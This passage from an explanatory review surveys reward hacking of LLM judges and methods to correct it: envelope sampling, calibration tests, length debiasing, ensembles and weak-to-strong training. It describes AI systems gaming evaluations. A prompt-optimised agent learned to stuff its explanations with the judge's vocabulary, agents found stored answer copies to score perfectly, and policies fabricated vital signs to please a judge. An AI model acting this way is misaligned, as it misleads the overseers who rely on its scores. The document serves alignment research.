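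The developer cannot calculate *C* because it depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true and corrected rewards both lie within some distance of the judge's, and find the ρ that minimizes the worst possible *C*. This ρ, called the envelope, takes the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward within that distance would give each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The assumption is a rough model of the judge because it limits how wrong the judge can be, but Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually cannot check it.

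The developer can train a policy on the uncorrected judge, sample its outputs, and discard some of the common ones so that rare outputs make up more of the sample. People label the rest, the developer corrects the judge with those labels, and training starts again from the original model. The method therefore requires an extra training run.

Sampling from the envelope can save many labels. Suppose the bad 1% consists of 100 different outputs, and each label corrects the judge only on the output that received it. With β = 10, the paper's theorem implies that after 7,100 labels on the original model's outputs, there is still a 95% chance that at least 96% of the trained model's outputs will be bad. About 1,540 labels on outputs from the envelope give a 95% chance of correcting all 100, which would make bad outputs vanishingly rare. In this theoretical model, no way of choosing which outputs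 to label could do fundamentally better.

In the first experiment, the policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and Qwen3-8B judged how complete the notes were. This judge rewards notes that record vital signs such as blood pressure, even if the policy invented the readings. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true labels in place of physicians. For each sampling method, GPT-5.6 Sol read eight labelled notes and rewrote the judge's instructions, and the researchers then trained the policy against the new judge.

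Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, and note quality was 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the eight notes came from the original model, training raised the share to 19.8% and lowered quality to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658, so the envelope prevented most of the damage but hardly improved the notes. An earlier set of models gave similar results, though from a single run.

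The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B chose between a right and a wrong answer to trivia questions after the user had suggested the wrong one. The researchers instructed the judge to reward agreement, so they knew its error in advance, and they calculated the effect of training from the tilt formula instead of training a model. The model was originally wrong 3.1% of the time. At β = 4, the calculated error rate rose to 37.7% with the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers still left the rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and so gave no information about the judge's mistake. With 256 labels from the envelope, the rate was 2.1%.

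A simpler method works nearly as well in these cases. The developer can label random outputs from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge, without discarding any. In the sycophancy test, this reduced the error to 4.8%. In the clinical test, midway through training, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes when the labeled outputs came from the original model, 4 with the envelope and 1 with the simpler method. Most of the benefit in these two experiments therefore came from labeling the kinds of output that training produces. The envelope did much better in a simulation where the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. There, the policy trained on the uncorrected judge produced mainly the kind the judge overrated most, so labeling its outputs corrected that error and left the other three.

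### Testing the correction on each new policy

A developer can also check whether an old correction still works before relying on it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into estimates of the true score, using labelled answers from one policy. For each new policy, they label 50 to 200 of its answers and test whether the true score minus the estimate averages zero. If it does, they reuse the curve. If not, they either fit a new one or decline to report how good the policy is.

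They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores as the truth. The original policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The correction passed the test for a second copy of that policy, for the same model with different instructions, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy instructed to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the policies was still right, so only the estimate of the unhelpful policy's quality had to be discarded.

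The test would easily catch the stale PPI correction in the 3B Qwen example, where the average difference would be about −42 points, with a standard error of about nine with 50 labels. It could miss a small change or two errors that cancel. To catch errors that cancel, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separately within ten bands of the judge's scores, a simple form of the calibration within groups described earlier.

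None of the five policies had been trained against the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how often a correction still works after such training. A policy might also pass at one point in training and fail later, so a developer would need to repeat the test with new labels each time.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan-Gladen, using a judge with an average *J* of 0.41. When the calibration set resembled the answers under test, their intervals were one-ninth as wide as Rogan-Gladen's. When they changed the mix of outcomes in the calibration set, their estimates were off by up to 0.14, while Rogan-Gladen stayed nearly unbiased. The same trade-off exists between PPI and Rogan-Gladen.

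### A judge that stayed calibrated

The best evidence that a judge can stay calibrated when a model is trained against it comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). Their judge is a typed decision model, made by adding a component to a 27-billion-parameter language model. They asked it whether each answer was correct, averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and fitted two calibration parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They then froze the judge and trained a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on the judge's probabilities.

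The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key. Training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The researchers also checked all 25,600 training answers against the key, without showing the policy the results. The judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy wasn't learning to inflate the reward. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, was 0.074.

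Something other than the new component probably prevented judge hacking. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tried the same underlying model as an ordinary judge, reading its next-word probabilities. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.141, but it also undervalued the policy's answers throughout, and it raised accuracy to 75.5%. The judge's size relative to the policy cannot be the whole explanation either, because Wang's 7B judge was about 15 times the size of the smaller policy, a similar ratio, and its false positive rate still tripled. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge may have been better at mathematics than Wang's. The two experiments also differ in their problems, policies and training methods, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

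The calibration did break in another experiment, where the policy trained only on problems that the original model mostly got wrong. The average reward was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The gap seems to come from calibrating on a mix of easy and hard problems. Far fewer of the answers to the hard problems were right. The policy does not seem to have caused the gap, since the judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They have not tried this, but in another test 100 labels reduced the calibration error on computer code from 0.142 to 0.090.

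The results come from one training run per reward, on mathematics only, with a judge much stronger than the policy being trained. They show that a frozen correction doesn't always fail, but not whether it would keep working with a weak judge or a longer run.

### An agent that learned its judge's vocabulary

Optimising a model's instructions can lead to judge hacking even when its weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions of an agent that reviews contracts and other documents, and keeps the versions that score well. One of the scores came from a judge that compared the agent's reasons with a human reviewer's. The rewritten instructions had the agent begin every explanation with standard phrases full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from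 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Wahi addresses this by putting fixed rules around the language models. A program rejects any change that adds too many edits or examples, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the format of the instructions. A second language model, which grades proposed changes, cannot overrule the program. If the pass rate falls after a change, the program reverses the change.

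In about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes or results. In six of these, the grading model had mistakenly approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. But none of the 13 was a phrasing trick, and a rule that reverses changes when the score falls cannot stop a change that raises it. Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the optimiser and expects these to expose blatant tricks of this kind. If the same judge grades the hidden cases, though, the right vocabulary should raise that score too.

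A more promising check is to plant cases that no honest review would pass, because this doesn't depend on knowing how the agent cheats. Some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts after finding stored copies of the answers. Without access to files, the score was 68.1%. The cheating was revealed when the agents passed a faulty case whose "correct" answer no honest review would produce. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as evidence of a leak.

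In the same report, Wahi describes spending four rounds adding instructions to a judge of code quality, including rules against specific defects it had treated too leniently. Exact agreement with reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%, or by two of 54 codebases. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. These are single runs on a small set, but they suggest that naming a failure in a judge's instructions may not stop it.

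### How far new labels go

The correction formulas remain valid for answers like those that people labelled, but they fail after training because the policy then gives different answers. New labels on the policy's current answers correct the estimate of the policy's accuracy, if people can judge those answers and there are enough labels.

Corrections to the judge's scores repair training only if they change which answers the judge prefers. Adjusting every score by the same formula does not change those preferences, as the tilt shows. In the sycophancy test, each label replaced the judge's score for one answer, so the researchers needed labels for all 116 answers to 58 questions to remove the error completely. In the clinical test, eight labelled notes were enough because a language model turned them into general instructions. Under one set of these instructions, any note with a fabricated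 set of numbers scores zero for vital signs. This is the clearest case so far in which the two approaches depend on each other, since the sampling method found the failure without anyone naming it, but the repair spread to new notes because a model described the failure in words.

A repaired judge may still have other errors, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. Developers usually respond by continuing to collect labels on the latest policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through the screen, describes a system that does this and concludes that keeping judges reliable under prolonged training is still an open problem. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested only one round of correction and left repeated rounds to future work. Developers can also remove biases they have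 identified, or train a critic to help the judge, but those methods have weaknesses too.

New labels also have to be correct. In Wahi's system, a software fault had reversed some of the human labels, so a contract missing legally required tax clauses counted as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the agent's rules on tax. Labelling mistakes may be much harder to notice when a model's work is too difficult for people to check. Even correct labels could be misleading if the model deliberately behaves well on the cases people label.

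## Whether removing a known bias from a reward model solves the problem

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates some feature of an answer can try to remove that feature's effect on the score. Length is the usual example. Reward models have favoured long answers since developers first used them to train language models, and policies trained on their scores learn to pad their answers. Removing this bias is hard because longer answers are sometimes better and length is correlated with other features that a reward model may overrate.

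### Ways to remove a length bias

The simplest method is a penalty:

new score = score − λ × length.

The developer chooses λ by hand. A second method estimates the correction from data. The developer fits a line to the scores of many answers, score ≈ *a* + *b* × length, and subtracts the slope:

new score = score − *b* × length.

Zeyu Huang and colleagues published a more flexible version in 2025, which replaces the line with a curve showing the average score at each length. The correction assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better, the regression also removes that real difference in quality from the scores.

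A third method, used in the 2024 system ODIN, gives the reward model two outputs and trains one to track answer length and the other to ignore it. The developer discards the length output before training a policy. ODIN's policies did better than ordinary ones when their answers were the same length. Two later groups failed to reproduce this advantage, but one compared answers of different lengths and the other may have had a failed training run.

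The fourth method edits the reward model's internals. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with any of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They fixed those neurons at their median values so that differences in these features would have less effect on the score. This changed under 2% of the neurons in each of two reward models.

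They used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, to compare their method with a penalty and with Huang's regression. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, while the worse answer does in the hard pairs. These are the results for FsfairX, one of the reward models.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
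| **Penalty** | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| **Regression** | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| **Neuron editing** | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression reversed the reward model's bias, so that it went from doing much better when the good answer was elaborate to doing much better when the good answer was plain. The overall score did not change, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the reversal. Neuron editing changed fewer than one in a thousand of this model's neurons and hardly affected the model.

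Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies on preferences labelled by each version of a second reward model, GRM. A Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 44.5% with the penalty and to 41.9% with neuron editing. Its unadjusted win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2% with the penalty but rose to 50.1% with neuron editing. Neuron editing did not shorten the answers, so the improvement did not come from removing padding.

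Developers can treat sycophancy the same way if they can measure it. In 2024, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations, then subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward. When they used one reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy increased with the number of candidates under the original reward and decreased under the corrected one. They did not measure whether the chosen answers were otherwise good.

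### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward model can push a policy towards another. They call this reward bias substitution. For example, if a reward model overrates both length and confidence and only the length bias is removed, the policy can still earn extra reward by sounding confident.

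To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each of three values of λ with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where a model has to write its own answer. On TriviaQA, the policies also stated their confidence.

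| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average length in tokens** | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| **MMLU accuracy** | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| **TriviaQA accuracy** | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| **Average stated confidence** | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| **AUROC of stated confidence** | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At λ = 8 it also made the policy less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

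Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to how reward models score hedging. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to more confident answers, and sometimes score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. Hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it further.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that the policy had switched to exploiting confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence affected the reward model's scores more after the penalty, and they did not count refusals. The size of the harm is uncertain because, with four seeds, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

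Shinoda and colleagues found a smaller possible case. Using the length penalty with GRM lowered the share of preferred answers that had more exclamation marks than their rivals, from 67.6% to 59.0%. But a Gemma policy trained on those preferences used more exclamation marks, 0.66 per answer instead of 0.50. This increase is small enough to be due to chance, and it did not appear with FsfairX.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

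Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of removing a bias by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check for changes in true quality and in other spurious features, which are features that do not themselves make answers better.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose** | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
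| **Stayed the same** | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| **Fell** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The class can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. A regression fitted to human preferences may have different side effects from one fitted to a language model's preferences.

They prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful removal from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates and any combination of such scores, and holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the test set.

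Suppose, adapting an example from the proof, that a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, each measured in standard deviations, and that only quality matters. In the test set the three are unrelated. Subtracting length leaves confidence + quality and raises the score's correlation with true quality from 0.58 to 0.71, so the correction will look like an improvement in every test on this set.

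The developer then trains a policy, and the features may be correlated in the starting model's answers. If they are normally distributed and β = 1 in the tilt formula from the previous section, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with everything in the score, including its correlation of 1 with itself. Quality and confidence are uncorrelated here, so quality rises by 1 plus its correlation with length when length is in the score, and by 1 when it isn't. The same holds for confidence, so removing length subtracts each remaining feature's correlation with length from that feature's increase.

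| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the middle two rows, the starting model's long answers hedge more than its short ones, so rewarding length had held confidence down, and removing that reward lets it rise. Only the starting model differs across the four rows; the reward model, the correction and the test results are identical.

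The word "substitution" can mislead, because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proof, the second feature decreases in the case they class as harmful substitution, so no new bias has replaced the old one.

The theorem also requires the test answers to differ from the starting model's answers. If they are the same and the developer knows β, the tilt formula predicts the effect of training. That prediction is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, as in the earlier example where 1% of outputs were bad. Fixed test sets still have some use despite the theorem. In 2025, Xueru Wen and colleagues compared ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of policies trained on them, and found a rank correlation of 0.61.

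### Testing the trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a positive result. A developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measuring true quality and every spurious feature in both policies' answers. This is true almost by definition, because those same quantities define the outcome classes, but it specifies what to measure. It also shows that the developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. With an incomplete list, the developer can claim at most that none of the listed features changed.

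They recommend testing with at least two starting models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty but leaves ranking accuracy unchanged. If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only a fraction of the bias. If quality improves at some fraction, that suggests the correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, length probably carried real information about quality.

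Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigations and found none with enough evidence to show that the bias had been successfully removed. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve improved the trained policy or the answers selected by the reward model, but the studies did not track the other features. Studies of the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. No study measured the policy's confidence. The survey therefore does not establish how common substitution is, and many of the twelve improvements may be real.

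They retested two methods, Huang's regression and one that removes a length direction from the reward model's final internal representation. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Across all prompts together, the regression cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, with four of the five reward models now tending to give shorter answers higher scores. Some prompts call for longer answers and also get higher scores, so a curve fitted across prompts can be wrong within each one.

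The regression slightly improved the chosen answers for two reward models, made them slightly worse for two and had no clear effect on the fifth. Removing the length direction helped four of the five. Both methods failed on a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which already slightly favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. As with the recent judges that penalise padding, correcting for a preference for longer answers was the wrong adjustment.

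### Removing many biases at once

If the trouble comes from correcting one feature at a time, a developer could try to remove many together. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to maximise

*I*(preference; answers) − λ × *I*(preference; bias).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The first term rewards the model for using the content of the answers, and the second penalises it if its preferences reveal a source of bias, such as which answer is longer. Mutual information also detects nonlinear relations. For example, if a reward model favours medium-length answers, its scores may have no linear correlation with length even though they depend on it.

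The second term is too hard to calculate directly, so Li and colleagues train another network to predict a bias, such as length, from the reward model's internal representation. They penalise the reward model when this network predicts well. The score cannot contain more information about length than the representation it comes from, so limiting that information in the representation also limits it in the score. This guarantee assumes that the other network predicts about as well as possible. If it doesn't, length may still influence the score undetected. The developer must also define and label each bias in advance. Li and colleagues did so for length, sycophancy and format, and report better results than earlier methods.

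Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a list of known biases. They split the reward model's representation into two parts and calculate the reward from only the first. A second network is trained to predict human preferences from the other part, while the reward model is trained to prevent this. The two parts together must still reconstruct the original representation, so information removed from one has to go into the other.

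The method assumes that the first part will hold the real causes of human preferences and the second part everything irrelevant. But it can infer those causes only from what predicts the preferences. If raters favour long answers, length predicts their choices, so training may move information about length into the part that sets the reward. Limiting how much information that part can hold does not distinguish real causes from spurious predictors. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that their reward model was less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

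In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove when such a separation is possible. They assume that hidden factors generate each answer and can be recovered from it. If the developer has a label for the bias, and the spurious factors vary enough with that label, a model can recover all the factors independent of the label. A reward based on those factors will not respond to the bias. However, if better answers also tend to be longer, the factors behind their quality may not be independent of length, in which case the method will discard them.

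Their second theorem requires several raters but no label for the bias. It assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and that these weights vary enough from rater to rater. The factors that all raters share can then be recovered. These are the genuine factors only if every rater cares about every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences every rater. Ng and colleagues note that a bias shared by every rater would be indistinguishable from a genuine factor. Length may be such a bias, since raters in many separate datasets tend to choose the longer answer.

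Their experiments on text test only the first theorem, because they gave the method a label for the bias. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers, usually the correct ones, then changed how often the phrase appeared with the correct answer in the test. The method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The models were small and old, and the bias was artificial.

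### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is the black-box alternative. The developer trains several reward models and lowers the score of any answer on which they disagree, for example by using

score = average − *k* × standard deviation.

Suppose three reward models give an answer the same score, and padding the answer raises one model's score by 3 points and leaves the other two unchanged. The average rises by 1 point and the standard deviation rises from zero to about 1.4. If the ensemble's score is the average minus *k* standard deviations, with *k* = 1, padding lowers it by about 0.4 points, even if nobody knows that the first model overrates length. But if padding raises all three scores by 1 point, the standard deviation stays at zero and the ensemble's score rises by 1 point, as much as a single model's would.

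According to Lamparth and colleagues, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that an ensemble of reward models chose significantly better answers than a single reward model did, but that exploits that worked on every member, such as writing longer summaries, persisted. Jain and colleagues in 2025 and Kohli in 2026 also found that the judges on a panel shared many of their errors.

Building the ensemble's reward models on different base models should remove some shared errors. Brian Christian and colleagues found in 2026 that reward models inherit value biases from the language models they are built on, and that these biases differ between model families. Using different base models would not remove errors that come from the human preferences used to train every reward model. Ng and colleagues reached the same limit for raters, and agreement among reward models is no better as evidence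 than agreement among people who share a bias.

### Whether the fault lies with explicit models

A length penalty is a very simple model of failure. It specifies that the score rises with length, but not how length relates to anything else in an answer. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty could be expected to increase confidence, because reward models favour confidence and brevity discourages hedging. A developer who had written down both tendencies would have had a reason to measure confidence. The substitution of one bias for another is thus an argument against short lists of biases and for also describing how biases are connected.

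But known connections do not always predict what training will do. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. This suggests a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not clearly increase in their training experiment.

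Longer lists of known biases are becoming easier to make. In 2026, Zifan Wang and colleagues ran an automated audit of the same Skywork reward model. They tested 17 candidate features and found ten that the reward model favoured and a stronger language model disfavoured, including fabricated quotations and triple spaces between words. The audit did not test stated confidence, which rose under the length penalty, and no audit can show that its list is complete.

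Statistical correction can also fail once training changes the answers. But the black-box approach can detect harm without a list of known biases, by measuring the quality of the trained policy's answers directly. Anyone who ran the TriviaQA test would have seen accuracy fall, even if they had never thought about confidence. A developer who ran only the multiple-choice test would have seen shorter answers, unchanged accuracy and no sign of a problem.

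## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

When a model outperforms every available labeller, developers may have to train it on labels from a weaker model and hope that it surpasses its teacher. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a way to study the future problem of supervising AI systems far more capable than people. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. GPT-4, trained with a modified loss on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

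They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student trained by teacher − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate, and the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels and 90% with true ones, the PGR is 50%.

A student can surpass its teacher because pretraining has already given it much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. It also tends not to learn the teacher's mistakes when they have no pattern, because it cannot predict them.

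### Two teachers with the same accuracy

Suppose two teachers label yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The first makes mistakes at random, while the second is wrong on exactly the 10% of questions that contain a negation.

The random teacher labels 90% of each kind of question correctly, so a student with enough labels learns to favour the right answer everywhere and ends up nearly 100% accurate. The other teacher's labels fit a simple rule, which is to reverse the answer whenever there is a negation. A student that learns this rule is wrong 10% of the time, like its teacher.

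The student can do worse than the teacher. Suppose a sixth of the questions contain a negation, and the teacher gets 60% of those wrong and all the others right, for an error rate of 10%. A student that learns to give the answer the teacher usually gives for each kind of question will get every negated question wrong, for an error rate of 17%. In practice, the student's prior knowledge may stop it from learning this pattern of errors.

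### Corrections that treat all labels alike

If a developer knows how often the teacher errs in each direction, for example from a calibration set, they can correct the training loss. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published the standard method in 2013. Let *a* be the share of true "yes" cases that the teacher labels "no", and *b* the share of true "no" cases that it labels "yes". Let *L*(yes) and *L*(no) be the student's loss if the right answer is "yes" or "no". When the teacher's label is "yes", the developer uses

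corrected loss = [(1 − *b*) *L*(yes) − *a* *L*(no)] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

When the label is "no", *a* and *b* are swapped, and so are the two losses. If errors are random, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on true labels. The denominator is Youden's *J*, as in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The correction matters most when the teacher makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 60% of questions of a certain kind, and the teacher labels 40% of those "yes" questions "no" but never labels a "no" question "yes". Only 36% of its labels are then "yes", so a student trained without the correction learns to answer "no". Dividing 36% by *J*, which is 0.6, recovers the 60%. If the two flip rates are equal and below one half, the student learns the right answer even without the correction, given enough labels.

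The correction makes the student's errors worse when the teacher fails on negations. Suppose both flip rates are 10% overall. The teacher answers "yes" to every negated question whose true answer is "no", so the formula estimates the share of "yes" answers to these questions as (1 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 112.5%. The corrected loss therefore pushes the student to become ever more confident in the wrong answer.

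Burns and colleagues' modified loss does not use flip rates. It rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes it as

loss = (1 − γ) × *L*(teacher's label) + γ × *L*(student's current answer).

The weight γ starts at zero and rises during training. Once it exceeds one half, the student's own answer outweighs a conflicting label. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, and students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. The method helped little, and sometimes hurt, when teacher and student were close in ability. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight benefit in a smaller test where γ was 0.2.

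This method needs no information about where the teacher errs, but it reinforces the student's own mistakes along with its knowledge. It can also make the student learn less of what the developer wants to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) approximated the method by training GPT-4o-mini on both the teacher's answers and GPT-4o-mini's own. The model stayed more accurate than when trained on the teacher's answers alone, but it learned less of the style the teacher was meant to teach.

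### Why a biased teacher leaves an error behind

Label refinement uses the strong model to improve the weak teacher's labels before training. The strong model reads several questions with the teacher's answers, then answers a new question itself, and its answer replaces the teacher's label for that question. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) that, under their assumptions, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels recovers the true function, however many labels there are.

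They assume that the strong model mixes several ways of answering, such as different personas, and that aligning it would change only how often it uses each one. The weak teacher uses the personas in the right proportions but answers imperfectly in each. A strong model trained directly on the teacher's labels also learns these imperfections. Mixing in the strong model's original answers doesn't help in general, because they use the personas in the wrong proportions, and this bias rarely cancels the bias from the teacher's imperfections.

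Refinement fails differently because the strong model has to infer the intended persona from the teacher's examples before answering with its own ability. If it infers the wrong persona 10% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong persona, no matter how many labels are collected. The teacher's bias can make this error more likely.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does recover the true function. It separates the personas in both models' answers and matches each of the teacher's personas to the most similar one in the strong model. It takes the proportions of the personas from the teacher and their answers from the strong model. This works only if the teacher's bias within a persona is smaller than the differences between personas.

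Somerstep and colleagues tried a simple version with four weak teachers and GPT-4o-mini as the student. Direct training taught the persona but made the student less accurate, while refinement preserved accuracy but taught the persona only partly. Sorting the strong model's answers into clusters, then training on the cluster closest to the teacher's answers, taught the persona and preserved accuracy. The procedure works because it assumes that the teacher errs in content but not in persona. They caution that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

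### Learning which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict which of the teacher's labels are right. They run the teacher on questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. The network learns to predict these marks from the teacher's activations at the last token of its answer. It then scores the teacher's labels on questions without known answers, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

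The method needs true labels for a related task but not for the target task. On chess puzzles, the network's AUROC for telling right moves from wrong ones rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

The table gives the accuracy of students trained on different labels. "Unfiltered" labels come from the teacher without any selection by trust.

| Task | Teacher and its accuracy | Student | Untrained | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
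|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, 43% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, 53% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, 4% | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma3-1B, 44% | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B, 29% | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
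| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, 7% | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Training on trusted labels usually worked almost as well as training on true ones. The MATH-500 result is especially informative because unfiltered labels made the student worse there, and because the network had been trained on a different, easier benchmark, GSM8K.

The general-knowledge results are weaker evidence of this. The network learned from about 100,000 MMLU training questions, and its AUROC for the Qwen teacher averaged 0.92 on five other benchmarks. The AUROC was nearly perfect on three of them, OpenBookQA and two parts of ARC. But the large MMLU training collection includes training questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network had probably been trained on many of them with their answers. The AUROC was 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on chess and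 applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell to 0.56, little better than guessing.

The chess results also show that removing wrong labels may not be enough. About 93% of the trusted OLMo labels were right, but the student scored 13 points lower than one trained on true labels. One possible reason is that a filter cannot supply right answers for the kinds of puzzle that the teacher always gets wrong. With the Qwen teacher, the student did better than one trained on true labels, but mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. A student trained on true labels for those same puzzles scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% for one trained on true labels for a random selection.

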